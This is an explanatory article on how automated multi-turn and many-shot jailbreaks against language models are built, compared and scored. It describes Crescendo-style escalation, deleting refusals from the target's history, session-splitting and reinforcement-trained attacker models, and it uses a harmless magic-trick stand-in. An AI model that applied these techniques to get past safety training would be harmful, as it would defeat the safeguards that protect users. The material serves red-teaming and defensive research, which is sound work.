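# Automated multi-turn and many-shot jailbreaks: how they are generated, why they transfer between models, and how their success is measured

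## Turns, shots and repeated attempts

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a safety-trained language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks were mostly single messages that people wrote by hand and shared online. Programs can now generate them. In one common method, a language model (the attacker model) sends messages to the model under attack (the target model) and adjusts them based on the replies. In another, a script fills a very long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with every request. Developers and outside researchers run such programs to find weaknesses. They have been puzzled to find that an attack built on one model often works on another, and that an attack's published success rate depends heavily on how many tries the researchers allowed and who judged the answers.

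### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its training data include much that no developer wants it to repeat on request, and at this stage it will continue almost any text in the same style. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to working weapon instructions, the model learns to refuse.

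Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they create attacks themselves and train the model to refuse those too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of technical safeguards, describe both methods as useful but imperfect. Human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, nobody can specify the desired behaviour precisely enough for every real use, and attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. Such training does not reliably remove information from the model, which could still answer but has a strong learned tendency to refuse.

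### The context window and learning from examples

A model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the answer being written. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023. Anthropic's current models take up to a million, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000.

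Text in the context window can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. If a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will very probably write French. This ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) recounts that researchers first demonstrated it in GPT-3. Ordinary users rely on it all the time.

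The trouble is that "an assistant that answers forbidden questions" is also a pattern. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, offer a simple mathematical picture of the conflict. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful answerer, with weight $\lambda$, and a safe one, with weight $1-\lambda$. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small but can hardly make it zero. Each example of a harmful answer is much more likely under the harmful component, so each one shifts the odds towards it. To bring the model within $\epsilon$ of the harmful answerer's level of risk, it is enough to supply

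$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

examples, where $\Delta$ measures how easily one can tell the two components apart. The weight $\lambda$ enters only through its logarithm. Training that makes $\lambda$ a thousand times smaller therefore does not multiply the number of examples by a thousand; it adds about $7/\Delta$ of them. The proof assumes that earlier text changes neither component, only the balance between them, which is a heavy simplification. It is better read as an intuition than as a forecast for any real model.

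### What the attacker can reach

Most attacks in this field are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send text and read the replies. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) specifies that such an attacker has no access to the model's parameters, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, its hidden internal states, any safety classifiers around it or the developer's standing instructions. A white-box attacker can see inside the model, and some white-box methods use its gradients to compute which change to a prompt would most raise the chance of a compliant answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published, can do this, but an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot. This is a large part of why people care whether attacks transfer between models.

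### Three meanings of "multi-shot"

In developers' customer documentation, a shot is an example. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* uses "few-shot or multishot prompting" to mean putting examples into a prompt. But in everyday English a shot is also a try, so "multi-shot jailbreak" can easily come to mean a long conversation or many repeated attempts. The target model receives quite different input in each case.

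Suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to explain how magic tricks work, and a tester wants it to explain a trick called the vanishing coin. In benchmarks, the request for this explanation is called a behaviour, which means a single harmful request that serves as the goal of an attack. The model refuses if the tester sends the request on its own.

The tester might hold a conversation, asking first about the history of coin magic and then about how performers direct an audience's attention. The model answers both. When the tester then asks about the vanishing coin, the context window already holds the two earlier questions and the answers the model wrote. Each exchange, consisting of a message and the model's own reply, is a turn.

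The tester could instead write a hundred short dialogues in which a user asks about a card or rope trick and an assistant readily explains it, add the question about the vanishing coin at the end, and send everything in a single prompt. Each invented question and answer is called a shot, and the target has not yet answered anything itself. When the prompt contains dozens or hundreds of shots, the method is called many-shot jailbreaking.

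Alternatively, the tester might ask, get a refusal, and ask again in different words in a new conversation. Each complete run of the attack is an attempt. On the twentieth attempt, the context window contains one message, and only the tester has a record of the nineteen earlier refusals.

| | Turns | Shots | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the assistant's earlier lines | The target model | The attacker, or another model | Nobody; each attempt starts afresh |
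| When the attacker can react | After every reply | Only after the final answer | Between attempts |
| Access needed | An ordinary chat window | Usually an interface that accepts an invented history | An ordinary chat window |

The notation in the literature follows the same division. Zhang and colleagues write the target's reply at turn $t$ as $r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$, where $q_t$ is the attacker's message and $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier pairs $(q_i, r_i)$. The target $\mathcal{M}$ produced every $r_i$ in that list, and a new attempt starts with the list empty. Wei and colleagues build a prompt that looks similar, $[x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x]$, but the answers $y_i$ come from a human author or another model.

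Many-shot and multi-turn attacks both place compliant text before the final request, which gives a model that continues patterns a pattern to continue. In a many-shot attack, the attacker invents the assistant's replies and can make them as compliant as they like. An attacker holding a real conversation has to work with what the target actually says, which is why the early turns tend to be innocent, but can change course when a reply goes badly. However, three of the five multi-turn attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare use messages planned before the conversation starts.

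Access differs because a chat application keeps the record of the conversation itself, while a programming interface, or API, generally leaves that to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer's program by default sends the full history with each request, and the customer may write the earlier assistant messages. This is a convenient way to supply examples for legitimate purposes, but in the plain-text format that the documentation shows, nothing marks which of the earlier answers the model really gave. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) noted that the basic form of their attack needed API access because the ChatGPT and Claude applications did not let a user insert an invented history.

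Researchers disagree about which attacks count as multi-turn. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, requires at least two attacker messages with the target's replies, or several coordinated conversations. It excludes single prompts that contain invented dialogues, and therefore many-shot jailbreaking. Yet it includes TAP, a method that grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, because what happens on one branch guides the others. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) classifies PAIR, a close relative of TAP, as single-turn. In that study, PAIR's attacker model queries the target up to five times and learns from each reply, but the target never sees the earlier queries. The multi-turn attacks in the same comparison get one attempt of at most five turns, so they can also send five messages, but the target sees the earlier exchanges each time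 it replies.

An attack's budget is the number of messages, retries and restarts it may use. A larger budget can raise the chance of success even when the target remembers nothing from earlier tries. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time with prompt injections, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that figure.

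A model's resistance to single harmful messages can change without a similar change in its resistance over a conversation. Anthropic tested the two separately on Claude Mythos 5.1. When a harmful request came as a single message, the model answered badly a little more often than other recent Claude models had. Over whole conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

### From a few examples to trained attackers

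Work on shots began in 2023, when context windows were short. Wei and colleagues put a few harmful question-and-answer pairs before the real request and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 81% on GPT-4, using behaviours from AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests. ASR is the share of behaviours for which a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts the attack as successful. They also found that putting a few examples of refusal before the conversation cut the success rate of an existing attack on the open-weight model Llama 2 from 21% to zero.

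Context windows then grew much larger, and in April 2024 Anil and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested prompts with hundreds of examples. On Claude 2.0, five shots did not work at all on their harmful requests and 256 worked consistently, with success rising along a predictable curve in between. Wei and colleagues got 81% from only a few examples, but they used different models and requests, so the results do not contradict each other. The difference is a reason not to quote any number of shots as "enough". The longest prompts Anil and colleagues used on these requests ran to about 70,000 tokens, so a current million-token window would hold fourteen of them.

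Crescendo introduced gradual escalation in the same year, without fabricating any conversation history. It starts with a harmless question and leads the target towards the forbidden one, using the target's own answers. Later systems divided the work. X-Teaming, for example, uses separate agents for planning, writing and checking.

By 2025 researchers were training the attacker model instead of just instructing it. Jailbreak-R1, which writes single-turn prompts, is trained first to imitate existing attacks and then to produce varied ones. Reinforcement learning then improves it by rewarding successful jailbreaks. Other groups have since trained attackers for whole conversations. Li and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, count 45 multi-turn methods of all kinds.

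The many attack methods had become hard to compare because each used its own budget and judge. MT-JailBench (May 2026) runs five of the known attacks under the same limits, and their ranking changes substantially when the limits or the judge change.

### Why developers attack their own models

The simplest reason for researchers to develop these attacks is that someone else will if they don't. When Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, it argued that the attack was so simple that others would probably soon discover it independently, and that such failures should be worked on before models became capable of serious harm. It had already briefed other developers and put some mitigations in place. Automating the attacks also helps with adversarial training, which needs a supply of them, because a program can write them faster than people can.

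Automation lets researchers test many attacks on a large number of requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the research institute AI4I, tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The institute's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. A panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success. Both targets resisted most of the attacks. Fixed disguises for a harmful request had almost stopped working, and the remaining successes came mainly from attacks that adapt over repeated tries.

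## How an automated attacker runs a conversation

An adaptive attack must use each reply to decide what to send next. A human tester can use judgment, but a program needs explicit rules, and published attacks differ mainly in those rules. To run five attacks under the same limits in MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues first had to break the attacks into components, which also serve as a good introduction to the whole field.

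### One pass through the loop

The program begins with a behaviour, $x$, and a strategy, which is a general idea of how to get there: a role for the attacker to play, say, or an order in which to raise topics. The attacker model writes a message, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. A controller then picks one of four actions. It can advance to the next turn, retry the current turn with a reworded message, restart from an earlier point, or stop. Zhang and colleagues write turn $t$ as

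$$q_t \sim \mathcal{G}(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}; \gamma), \qquad r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x), \qquad a_t = \mathcal{C}(H_t, e_t).$$

The equation for the target's reply, $r_t$, is the one given earlier. Everything else belongs to the attacker, and it comes in five modules:

- The strategy, $\pi$, is the same for every behaviour in some attacks. In others, a language model invents new ones for each behaviour.
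- Prompt generation, $\mathcal{G}$, turns the strategy into actual messages. It may also draw on the history and on earlier scores, $e_{<t}$. The setting $\gamma$ records whether it writes all the messages beforehand or one at a time during the conversation.
- The evaluation function, $\mathcal{E}$, is the judge. Its output, $e_t$, may be a yes or no, a score, or a measure of how close the reply is to the goal.
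- Flow control, $\mathcal{C}$, chooses the action $a_t$.
- Prompt refinement, $\mathcal{U}$, comes in only when the controller orders a retry. It repairs the message that failed, $q_t \leftarrow \mathcal{U}(q_t, e_t)$, and keeps the purpose of that turn.

The symbol $\sim$ means that the attacker model samples its message, so the same attack on the same target can go differently twice.

In MT-JailBench, three of the five attacks use a judge that scores replies from 1 to 5. A refusal gets 1, a warning or some general information gets 2, a reply that engages with the harmful request without fulfilling it gets 3 or 4, and a complete answer gets 5.

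### An invented run

Suppose the tester who wanted the vanishing coin explained now uses a program to run the conversation. The program retries when the judge gives a 1, stops at a 5 and otherwise moves to the next turn. It is limited to five turns, three retries per turn and ten interactions in total. An interaction is one message and its reply, whether or not they stay in the conversation. The scores are made up.

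| Interaction | Message | Earlier exchanges the target can see | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $q_1$, on the history of coin magic | None | 2 | Advance |
| 2 | $q_2$, on directing an audience's attention | $(q_1, r_1)$ | 2 | Advance |
| 3 | $q_3$, on the vanishing coin | $(q_1, r_1), (q_2, r_2)$ | 1 | Retry |
| 4 | $q_3'$, a rewording of $q_3$ | $(q_1, r_1), (q_2, r_2)$ | 3 | Advance |
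| 5 | $q_4$, on what the last reply left out | $(q_1, r_1), (q_2, r_2), (q_3', r_3')$ | 5 | Stop |

The refusal used up one interaction, but the program deleted $q_3$ and the refusal before it sent the rewording. By interaction 5, the target's context therefore contains three exchanges, none of them a refusal.

The attacker model needs a record of what failed. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) therefore gave the attacker and the target separate histories in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, the Microsoft paper that introduced Crescendo. Their program removes a refused question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused. The attacker's history also includes a summary and a score for each reply that was not a refusal. They compare the deletion to editing a question in ChatGPT. When they ran the attack by hand on chat applications without an edit button,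 they had to restart the conversation.

### Five attacks in the same frame

*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) escalates gradually, as Crescendo does, but steers the conversation by measuring how close each reply is in meaning to the goal. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) is named after the psychological finding that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan had already compared Crescendo to this effect.

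ActorBreaker, the attack in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), first lists "actors", meaning people or things connected with the goal. For the vanishing coin, these might be a famous magician, a maker of props and a textbook. The program then plans a separate conversation around each actor. *X-Teaming* (2025) has a language model write more detailed strategies, each with a persona, a context, an approach and a plan for every turn.

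The table lists the modules of each attack as Zhang and colleagues implemented them. Their versions differ from the originals in some ways. For example, Crescendo originally had its own judges, but their version uses the 1-to-5 score.

| Attack | Evaluation function | Strategy | Prompt generation | Refinement | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Score from 1 to 5 | Fixed template with examples | Responsive: writes each message from the history | Rewrites the message in light of the reply | Retries on a score of 1, otherwise advances |
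| Chain of Attack | Yes or no | Fixed template with examples | Planned: writes several sequences and picks one | Rewrites in light of the reply, staying about as close to the goal as the original message | Advances, goes back or retries according to similarity to the goal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Safe or unsafe | Fixed templates leading from a harmless request to the goal | Planned: writes several sequences and merges them | Inserts an intermediate step, or brings the target's last reply into line with its prompt | Retries when the reply contains a stock refusal phrase |
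| ActorBreaker | Score from 1 to 5 | Generated: actors linked to the goal | Planned: writes one sequence per actor | Rewrites in light of the reply and the original plan | Retries on refusal; restarts with another actor if the sequence fails |
| X-Teaming | Score from 1 to 5 | Generated: persona, context, approach and turn plan | Responsive: takes the first message from the plan, later ones from plan and history | Uses written criticism to revise the message | Advances only on a new best score; restarts with another strategy if the first fails |

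Chain of Attack has the most unusual controller. At each turn it puts the message to the target twice, once within the conversation and once on its own. Let $S(t)$ be the similarity between the goal and the reply given in the conversation, and $S'(t)$ the similarity for the reply given without any history. The attack advances if

$$S(t) > S(t-1) \quad \text{and} \quad S(t) > S'(t),$$

that is, if the reply is closer to the goal than the last one was and the conversation itself has helped. If $S(t)$ is below both of the other values, the earlier turns seem to be doing harm and the program goes back a step. In mixed cases it rewrites the current message. The test is a neat one, since it separates the effect of the context from the effect of the wording, but it costs an extra query every time.

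X-Teaming refines failed messages with TextGrad, a method that borrows terms from neural network training but uses no calculus. One call to a language model writes a criticism (the "loss") of the failed message, a second turns the criticism into advice (the "gradient"), and a third rewrites the message using that advice.

The controllers would also have handled the invented run differently. Crescendo's rule lets the program advance after the second message because a score of 2 is not a refusal. Under X-Teaming's rule, the program would have had to rewrite that message before moving on, since a second 2 is no improvement on the first. Crescendo's looser rule suits an attack that spends its early turns collecting background, because those turns may be useful without raising the score. X-Teaming's stricter rule keeps a conversation from wandering but requires more retries.

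### Messages planned in advance and messages written in response

The methods in the table differ most in how they generate prompts. Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker write the whole sequence $Q = (q_1, \ldots, q_T)$ before the target receives any message, so $Q \sim \mathcal{G}(\pi, x)$ does not depend on the conversation history. Crescendo and X-Teaming use the target's reply to each message to write the next one.

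Planning the messages in advance saves queries to the target, which are usually the resource that matters. The attacker model can draft several complete sequences and discard most of them before sending the first message. Chain of Attack selects the sequence whose messages cover the widest range of similarity to the goal, from remote to close. A tester can also send the same planned sequence to several targets, so any difference in the results comes from the targets or from chance.

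The weakness is that a planned message can assume an answer the target never gave. For example, $q_3$ might ask for more about "the second method you described" when the target described only one. A responsive attacker would have caught the error. It can also quote the target's own words back, and there is some evidence that this matters. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan tested a mild request on Llama 2 70B, asking it to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word after two turns on the history of swearing. They estimated the probability of compliance at 99.9% when the final request referred to the word only as "it", and below 1% when the request named the word.

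This is a single example on an old model, and the measure of compliance was whether the reply would open with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot". It is also limited as evidence for responsive writing, because the topic of the previous answer was never in doubt and an attacker could easily have written "it" in advance. Responsive writing should help more when the target's answers are hard to predict.

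Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches within one system. On 50 behaviours, the planned sequence alone succeeded 28% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Letting the program revise messages and change course in response to the replies raised the success rate to 68%. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 4% to 28%. Both models were already dated by 2025. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of responding to replies, because the program with feedback could run for up to 20 iterations in a conversation of at most five turns, and some of its advantage may have come from having more tries.

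Most attacks mix planning and responding. Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker rewrite planned messages when a reply goes badly, and X-Teaming has a plan for each turn but composes the messages as it goes. "Planned" and "responsive" here describe how an attack writes its first draft. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled comparison of five attacks, the two responsive ones did better than the other three, though they also differ from them in other ways.

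Responsive attacks are hard to study, however. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan point out that nobody can easily collect them into a fixed test set, because every later message depends on what a particular model said. Similarly, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AMT-X* that if the attacker improvises, two runs of the "same" attack can diverge completely, and researchers can't tell which part of it worked.

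AMT-X fixes the stages of the conversation but not the wording. It divides an attack into phases, each with an objective, a limit on turns and a checklist for judging whether the objective has been met. After every reply, a language model rates how firmly the target refused, how cooperative it was and how much of the forbidden content it disclosed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller then checks, in order, whether the checklist is complete enough, whether the reply suggests that the target is ready for the next phase anyway, and whether the target has already disclosed so much that the program can skip to the last phase. If none of these conditions is met and the phase has used up its turns, the program moves on regardless. The ratings are made at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the same conversation should always lead to the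 same decision, although the messages can still vary between runs.

### Four ways of organising a harmful goal

The loop so far follows one conversation at a time. In their review of the field, Li and colleagues describe a more general version in which $K_t$ conversations run side by side at turn $t$. The attacker keeps a shared record of what it has learned from all of them, and a function $\Omega$ picks out or assembles the answer that goes to the judge. If $T$ is the goal, $\mathcal{H}_t$ the set of all the histories and $\mathcal{J}$ the judge, the attack succeeds when

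$$\mathcal{J}(\Omega(\mathcal{H}_t), T) \geq \tau \quad \text{for some } t \leq N,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $N$ the limit on turns. In the simplest case, $\Omega$ returns the target's latest reply. It can also combine pieces from different conversations, so an attack may succeed even though no single reply contains the harmful answer.

Li and colleagues use this version to sort attacks by where the harmful intent appears. In a dialogue-escalation attack, it appears in the content of the conversation, where early turns supply a context that makes the final request look like a natural next step. Foot-in-the-Door is a pure example. This category also includes attacks that split a goal into harmless-looking questions within one conversation.

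In a strategy-refinement attack, the attacker keeps the same goal but changes its approach. Some methods follow a schedule written by a person, some use scores to search for a better approach, and others have a language model reason about what went wrong and decide what to try next. GOAT, presented in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024), is of the third kind. The researchers at Meta described seven attack techniques to a general-purpose model and prompted it to reason, before each message, about the target's last reply, the available techniques and the next step. GOAT is also classed as an escalation attack because it builds up context over the conversation.

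A trajectory-branching attack explores several conversations and uses what happens in one to decide what to do in the others. Running several attempts and keeping the best doesn't count as branching, because nothing passes between them. The standard example is TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023). Its attacker model writes $b$ variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model helps to prune them until at most $w$ remain. This repeats for up to $d$ rounds. With $b = 2$ and $w = 4$, a round produces at most eight candidates and keeps at most four. Setting $b = 1$ and switching off the pruning gives PAIR, the single-line method that TAP extends. Each TAP branch consists of rewritten versions of one prompt, whereas *Tempest* (2025) branches over multi-turn conversations. It expands several continuations at once and passes signs of partial compliance from one branch to the rest. Li and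 colleagues classify Tempest as both branching and refinement.

Finally, a session-splitting attack divides the goal across separate conversations. The attacker might ask in one how performers hold a coin and in another how tailors cut a sleeve, without mentioning a trick in either. The attacker then combines the answers outside any conversation. Some systems use different agents to divide the goal, ask the questions and combine the answers. This is a serious problem for defences because someone who can see only one of the conversations may find nothing to object to.

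An attack can carry more than one of these labels, and most do. Of the 45 methods in the review's coding, 40 use escalation and 32 use refinement, while only eight branch and three split the goal across sessions. Exactly the same pair of labels, escalation plus refinement, applies to 23 methods, including Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker (under its other name, ActorAttack), X-Teaming and GOAT. The taxonomy therefore separates the rare designs from the common ones well, but it does little to distinguish the common ones from each other. The five modules are more useful for that.

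Two reviewers labeled the methods independently and agreed on 40 of the 45. They disagreed mostly over whether an attack updated its strategy during the conversation or planned it in advance, and over whether separate branches were coordinated. So a planned attack is sometimes hard to tell from a responsive one, even after reading the paper.

All of these attacks start from a goal that somebody supplies. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), another system from Meta, needs no such goal. It receives only a description of a policy, some attack techniques and a few examples. An outer loop invents opening messages and records which ones worked (the next section covers attackers with a memory). An inner loop extends each opening into a conversation, and a judge checks each reply.

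Against Llama 4 Maverick, FERRET's three-turn conversations led to policy violations 21.7% of the time, compared with 13.7% when it was limited to a single message. GOAT scored 18.1% over three turns, but it was given the same broad policies instead of the specific goals it was designed for. Testers find more violations with extra turns, but this doesn't show that a third message is more persuasive than a first, because a longer conversation also gives the judge more replies in which to find a violation.

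### Where the loop breaks

The judge's scores determine both whether the attack counts as a success and what the program does next, so a wrong score can change the conversation as well as the final count. If the judge is too lenient, the program stops at a vague answer when it could have pressed for a better one. If the judge is too strict, the program continues past a success, or deletes a useful reply and rewrites the message that produced it.

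Judges that need little compute make both kinds of mistake. Yang and colleagues considered a toxicity classifier, which rates how offensive a text is, but it gave only 0.0079 to a polite reply that contained forbidden instructions. They also rejected keyword matching, because a reply can open with "Sure" and then decline, and used a language model as the judge instead. Foot-in-the-Door still detects refusals by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it can miss refusals worded differently and mistake a reply that apologises before complying for a refusal.

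Russinovich, Salem and Eldan used GPT-4 to judge whether attacks had succeeded. In its explanations, it sometimes rated a reply as fulfilling the task but then labeled it a failure because such a reply would violate safety rules. They added a second judge to check the first one's explanation and overrule it when the reasoning made no sense. They report that this greatly reduced the number of missed successes, though the second judge also made some errors.

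Even when a judge works as intended, the measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Shen and colleagues ran AMT-X on six frontier models with seven harmful goals. Under a lenient standard, which a reply could meet by passing one critical item on a checklist, the attack succeeded in 97.6–100% of cases. When the answer had to be complete, real and usable, it succeeded in 66.7–78.6%. A program that stops as soon as it meets the lenient standard will often stop with an incomplete answer. A judge that reads only the latest reply can also miss a harmful answer that the target has given in pieces over several turns.

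An automated attack can also fail because the attacker model refuses to take part. The attacker is usually safety-trained itself, and Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, who also used GPT-4 in this role, warn that such a model may resist writing jailbreaks. A run that ends with the attacker's refusal provides no evidence about the target. Meta's researchers avoided this problem in both GOAT and FERRET by using a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

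Drift is harder to spot. An attacker model that keeps softening its messages to avoid refusals can end up in a pleasant conversation about something else. To prevent this, Chain of Attack requires a rewritten message to stay about as close in meaning to the goal as the original, and ActorBreaker uses its initial plan when it rewrites. AMT-X scores disclosure separately from cooperation, so that a friendly, talkative reply with nothing forbidden in it isn't counted as progress. Similarity of meaning is the least reliable of these checks, because a long, harmless essay on the right subject can be very similar to the goal. The target can drift too. When the target refuses in a Foot-in-the-Door conversation, a language model first checks whether the target's previous reply matched its prompt. If it didn't, the program tries to correct that reply before escalating further.

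Otherwise the loop ends when the budget runs out, and programs differ in what they count against it. In Crescendo's algorithm as printed, a refused question still uses up one of the ten rounds in a run, so ten refusals in a row end the run with nothing in the target's history. In AMT-X, if a message makes almost no progress in the later phases, the program deletes the exchange and restores the turn to the budget. So two attacks with a ten-turn limit may have sent very different numbers of messages.

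Restarts complicate the count further. In the more generous of MT-JailBench's two settings, X-Teaming may try ten strategies of up to five turns each, within a total of 50 interactions. Ten full-length strategies with no retries would use all 50, so each retry leaves fewer interactions for the last strategies. Chain of Attack, in its original form, keeps retrying and backtracking until it succeeds or runs out of interactions. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit turns and interactions separately, and count a message toward the interaction total even if the program later deletes it.

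## Attackers that learn from earlier attempts

Most of the programs described so far keep no information after a run ends. Crescendo may take ten rounds to find which wordings a target refuses, then start on the next behaviour with its original instructions. Researchers have tried two fixes. Some train the attacker model, so that past successes change its weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and have the program keep a written record, which the attacker model reads before writing its next message.

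### Rewarding only the end of a conversation

The training is reinforcement learning, the same family of methods that developers use to teach refusals. The attacker model holds many conversations with a target, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make messages from high-scoring conversations more likely. The three trained attackers discussed here, TROJail, MJ and CoFiBreak, all build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It runs a group of conversations about the same behaviour and compares each with the group's average. If conversation $i$ earns the score $e^{(i)}$, its advantage is

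$$A^{(i)} = \frac{e^{(i)} - \text{mean}(e)}{\text{std}(e)}.$$

Messages from conversations with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The difficulty is choosing what to score. Earlier trained attackers, such as Siren and MTSA, learned one turn at a time. They tried several candidate messages and favoured whichever drew the most harmful reply. This discourages the harmless opening that gradual escalation depends on. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts instead by scoring the harmfulness of the final reply.

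That score matches the attacker's aim but carries little information. Suppose a program holds four five-turn conversations about the vanishing coin and only one ends in an explanation, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each of the five messages in the successful conversation gets an advantage of about 1.7, even one that wasted a turn. Each message in the other three gets about −0.6, even if its conversation was going well until the last turn. If all four conversations fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which messages contributed to the result.

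### Scoring the turns in between

Xiong and colleagues looked for early signs that a conversation would succeed. They inserted messages, from mild to very harmful, into existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages raised the final score, but the most harmful ones lowered it to well below its starting level. They then compared successful conversations with failed ones. In the successful ones, the replies moved steadily closer in meaning to the goal, but their harmfulness jumped only at the last turn. The judge's score midway through a conversation would therefore have been a poor predictor of success.

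TROJail adds a reward for each of these signs. In simplified form, turn $t$ of a $T$-turn conversation earns

$$h_t = e_t + \frac{t}{T}\cos(x, r_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the harmfulness of the reply $r_t$, set to zero if the target refuses, and the cosine measures how close the reply is in meaning to the behaviour $x$. The factor $t/T$ makes closeness count for more later on. The credit for message $t$ is then

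$$A_t = A_{\text{final}} + \lambda \sum_{s=t}^{T} \tilde h_s,$$

where $A_{\text{final}}$ is the advantage based on the last reply, $\tilde h_s$ is $h_s$ standardised within the group, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the intermediate rewards. The sum starts at $t$, so a message gets intermediate credit only for its own turn and what came after it.

Xiong and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of four open-weight targets. With three attempts of up to five turns, these attackers succeeded 86.2% of the time on average across three benchmarks. The same training with only the final reward reached 81.4%, and X-Teaming, which involves no training, reached 73.1%. The intermediate rewards helped most on Gemma 2 9B, where the success rate was 65.4% with the final reward alone, 70.4% with the similarity term added, 75.5% with the harmfulness term added, and 77.8% with both. Against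 Qwen2.5 7B on HarmBench, however, the attacker trained on the final reward alone did slightly better than the one that also received intermediate rewards.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, dispense with the similarity measure and use only the judge's scores, but divide them up more carefully. Adding up the scores for a whole conversation and giving every message the total would credit a message at turn 4 for a success at turn 2. MJ counts only the scores from turn $t$ onwards, $R_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \cdots + e_T$, and compares them with the same quantity in the group's other conversations:

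$$A_t = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R_t)}{\text{std}(R_t)}.$$

A second version standardises the immediate score $e_t$ and the future total $R_{t+1}$ separately, then adds them with a fixed weight on the future part. If only the last reply received a score, $R_t$ would be the same at every turn and the first version would reduce to ordinary GRPO.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, the target it trained on, MJ's first version succeeded in 97.8% of cases and its second in 97.3%, again with three attempts of five turns each. TROJail reached 80.6% against the same target. SEMA, another trained attacker, reached 93.4%, although it learns only from the final reply. However, MJ's main results come from a newer and slightly larger attacker model than the other two used. When Park and colleagues repeated the training with the older model, MJ's two versions scored 90.1% and 93.9%, still well ahead of TROJail but no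 real improvement on SEMA.

The MJ ablation is a cleaner test because it keeps the attacker model the same. Giving every message the credit earned by the final reply produced a 97.2% success rate over three attempts, which is between the rates for the two versions of MJ. With a single attempt, the success rate was 84.1%, compared with 87.8% and 87.4% for MJ. Better credit assignment seems to make each attempt more reliable, but allowing three attempts mostly hides the difference. Leaving out future credit altogether had a larger effect, lowering the three-attempt rate to 90.6%.

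MJ was designed to give credit for preparation, but it also rewards early success. Because it adds up the scores of all five turns, a conversation that succeeds at once and carries on scores higher than one that succeeds at the end. The resulting attacker usually needed only one or two messages. Among its successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the first harmful answer came at turn 1.4 on average.

### Collapse onto a few patterns

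An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by finding a different attack once one works. It may open every conversation as the same invented researcher, ask for the same output format and change only the harmful request. This gives a high success rate, but a developer who patches that one pattern may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, add rewards for variety at two levels. At the coarse level, a language model labels the strategies used in each turn, and an attack earns more if its strategies are rare among the other attacks in its group. At the fine level, an attack earns more if its wording differs from that of its neighbours, both in the group and in earlier training. In simplified form,

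$$A = A_{\text{success}} + g\,(\lambda_1 A_{\text{strategy}} + \lambda_2 A_{\text{wording}}),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the attack passes a threshold for effectiveness and 0 otherwise.

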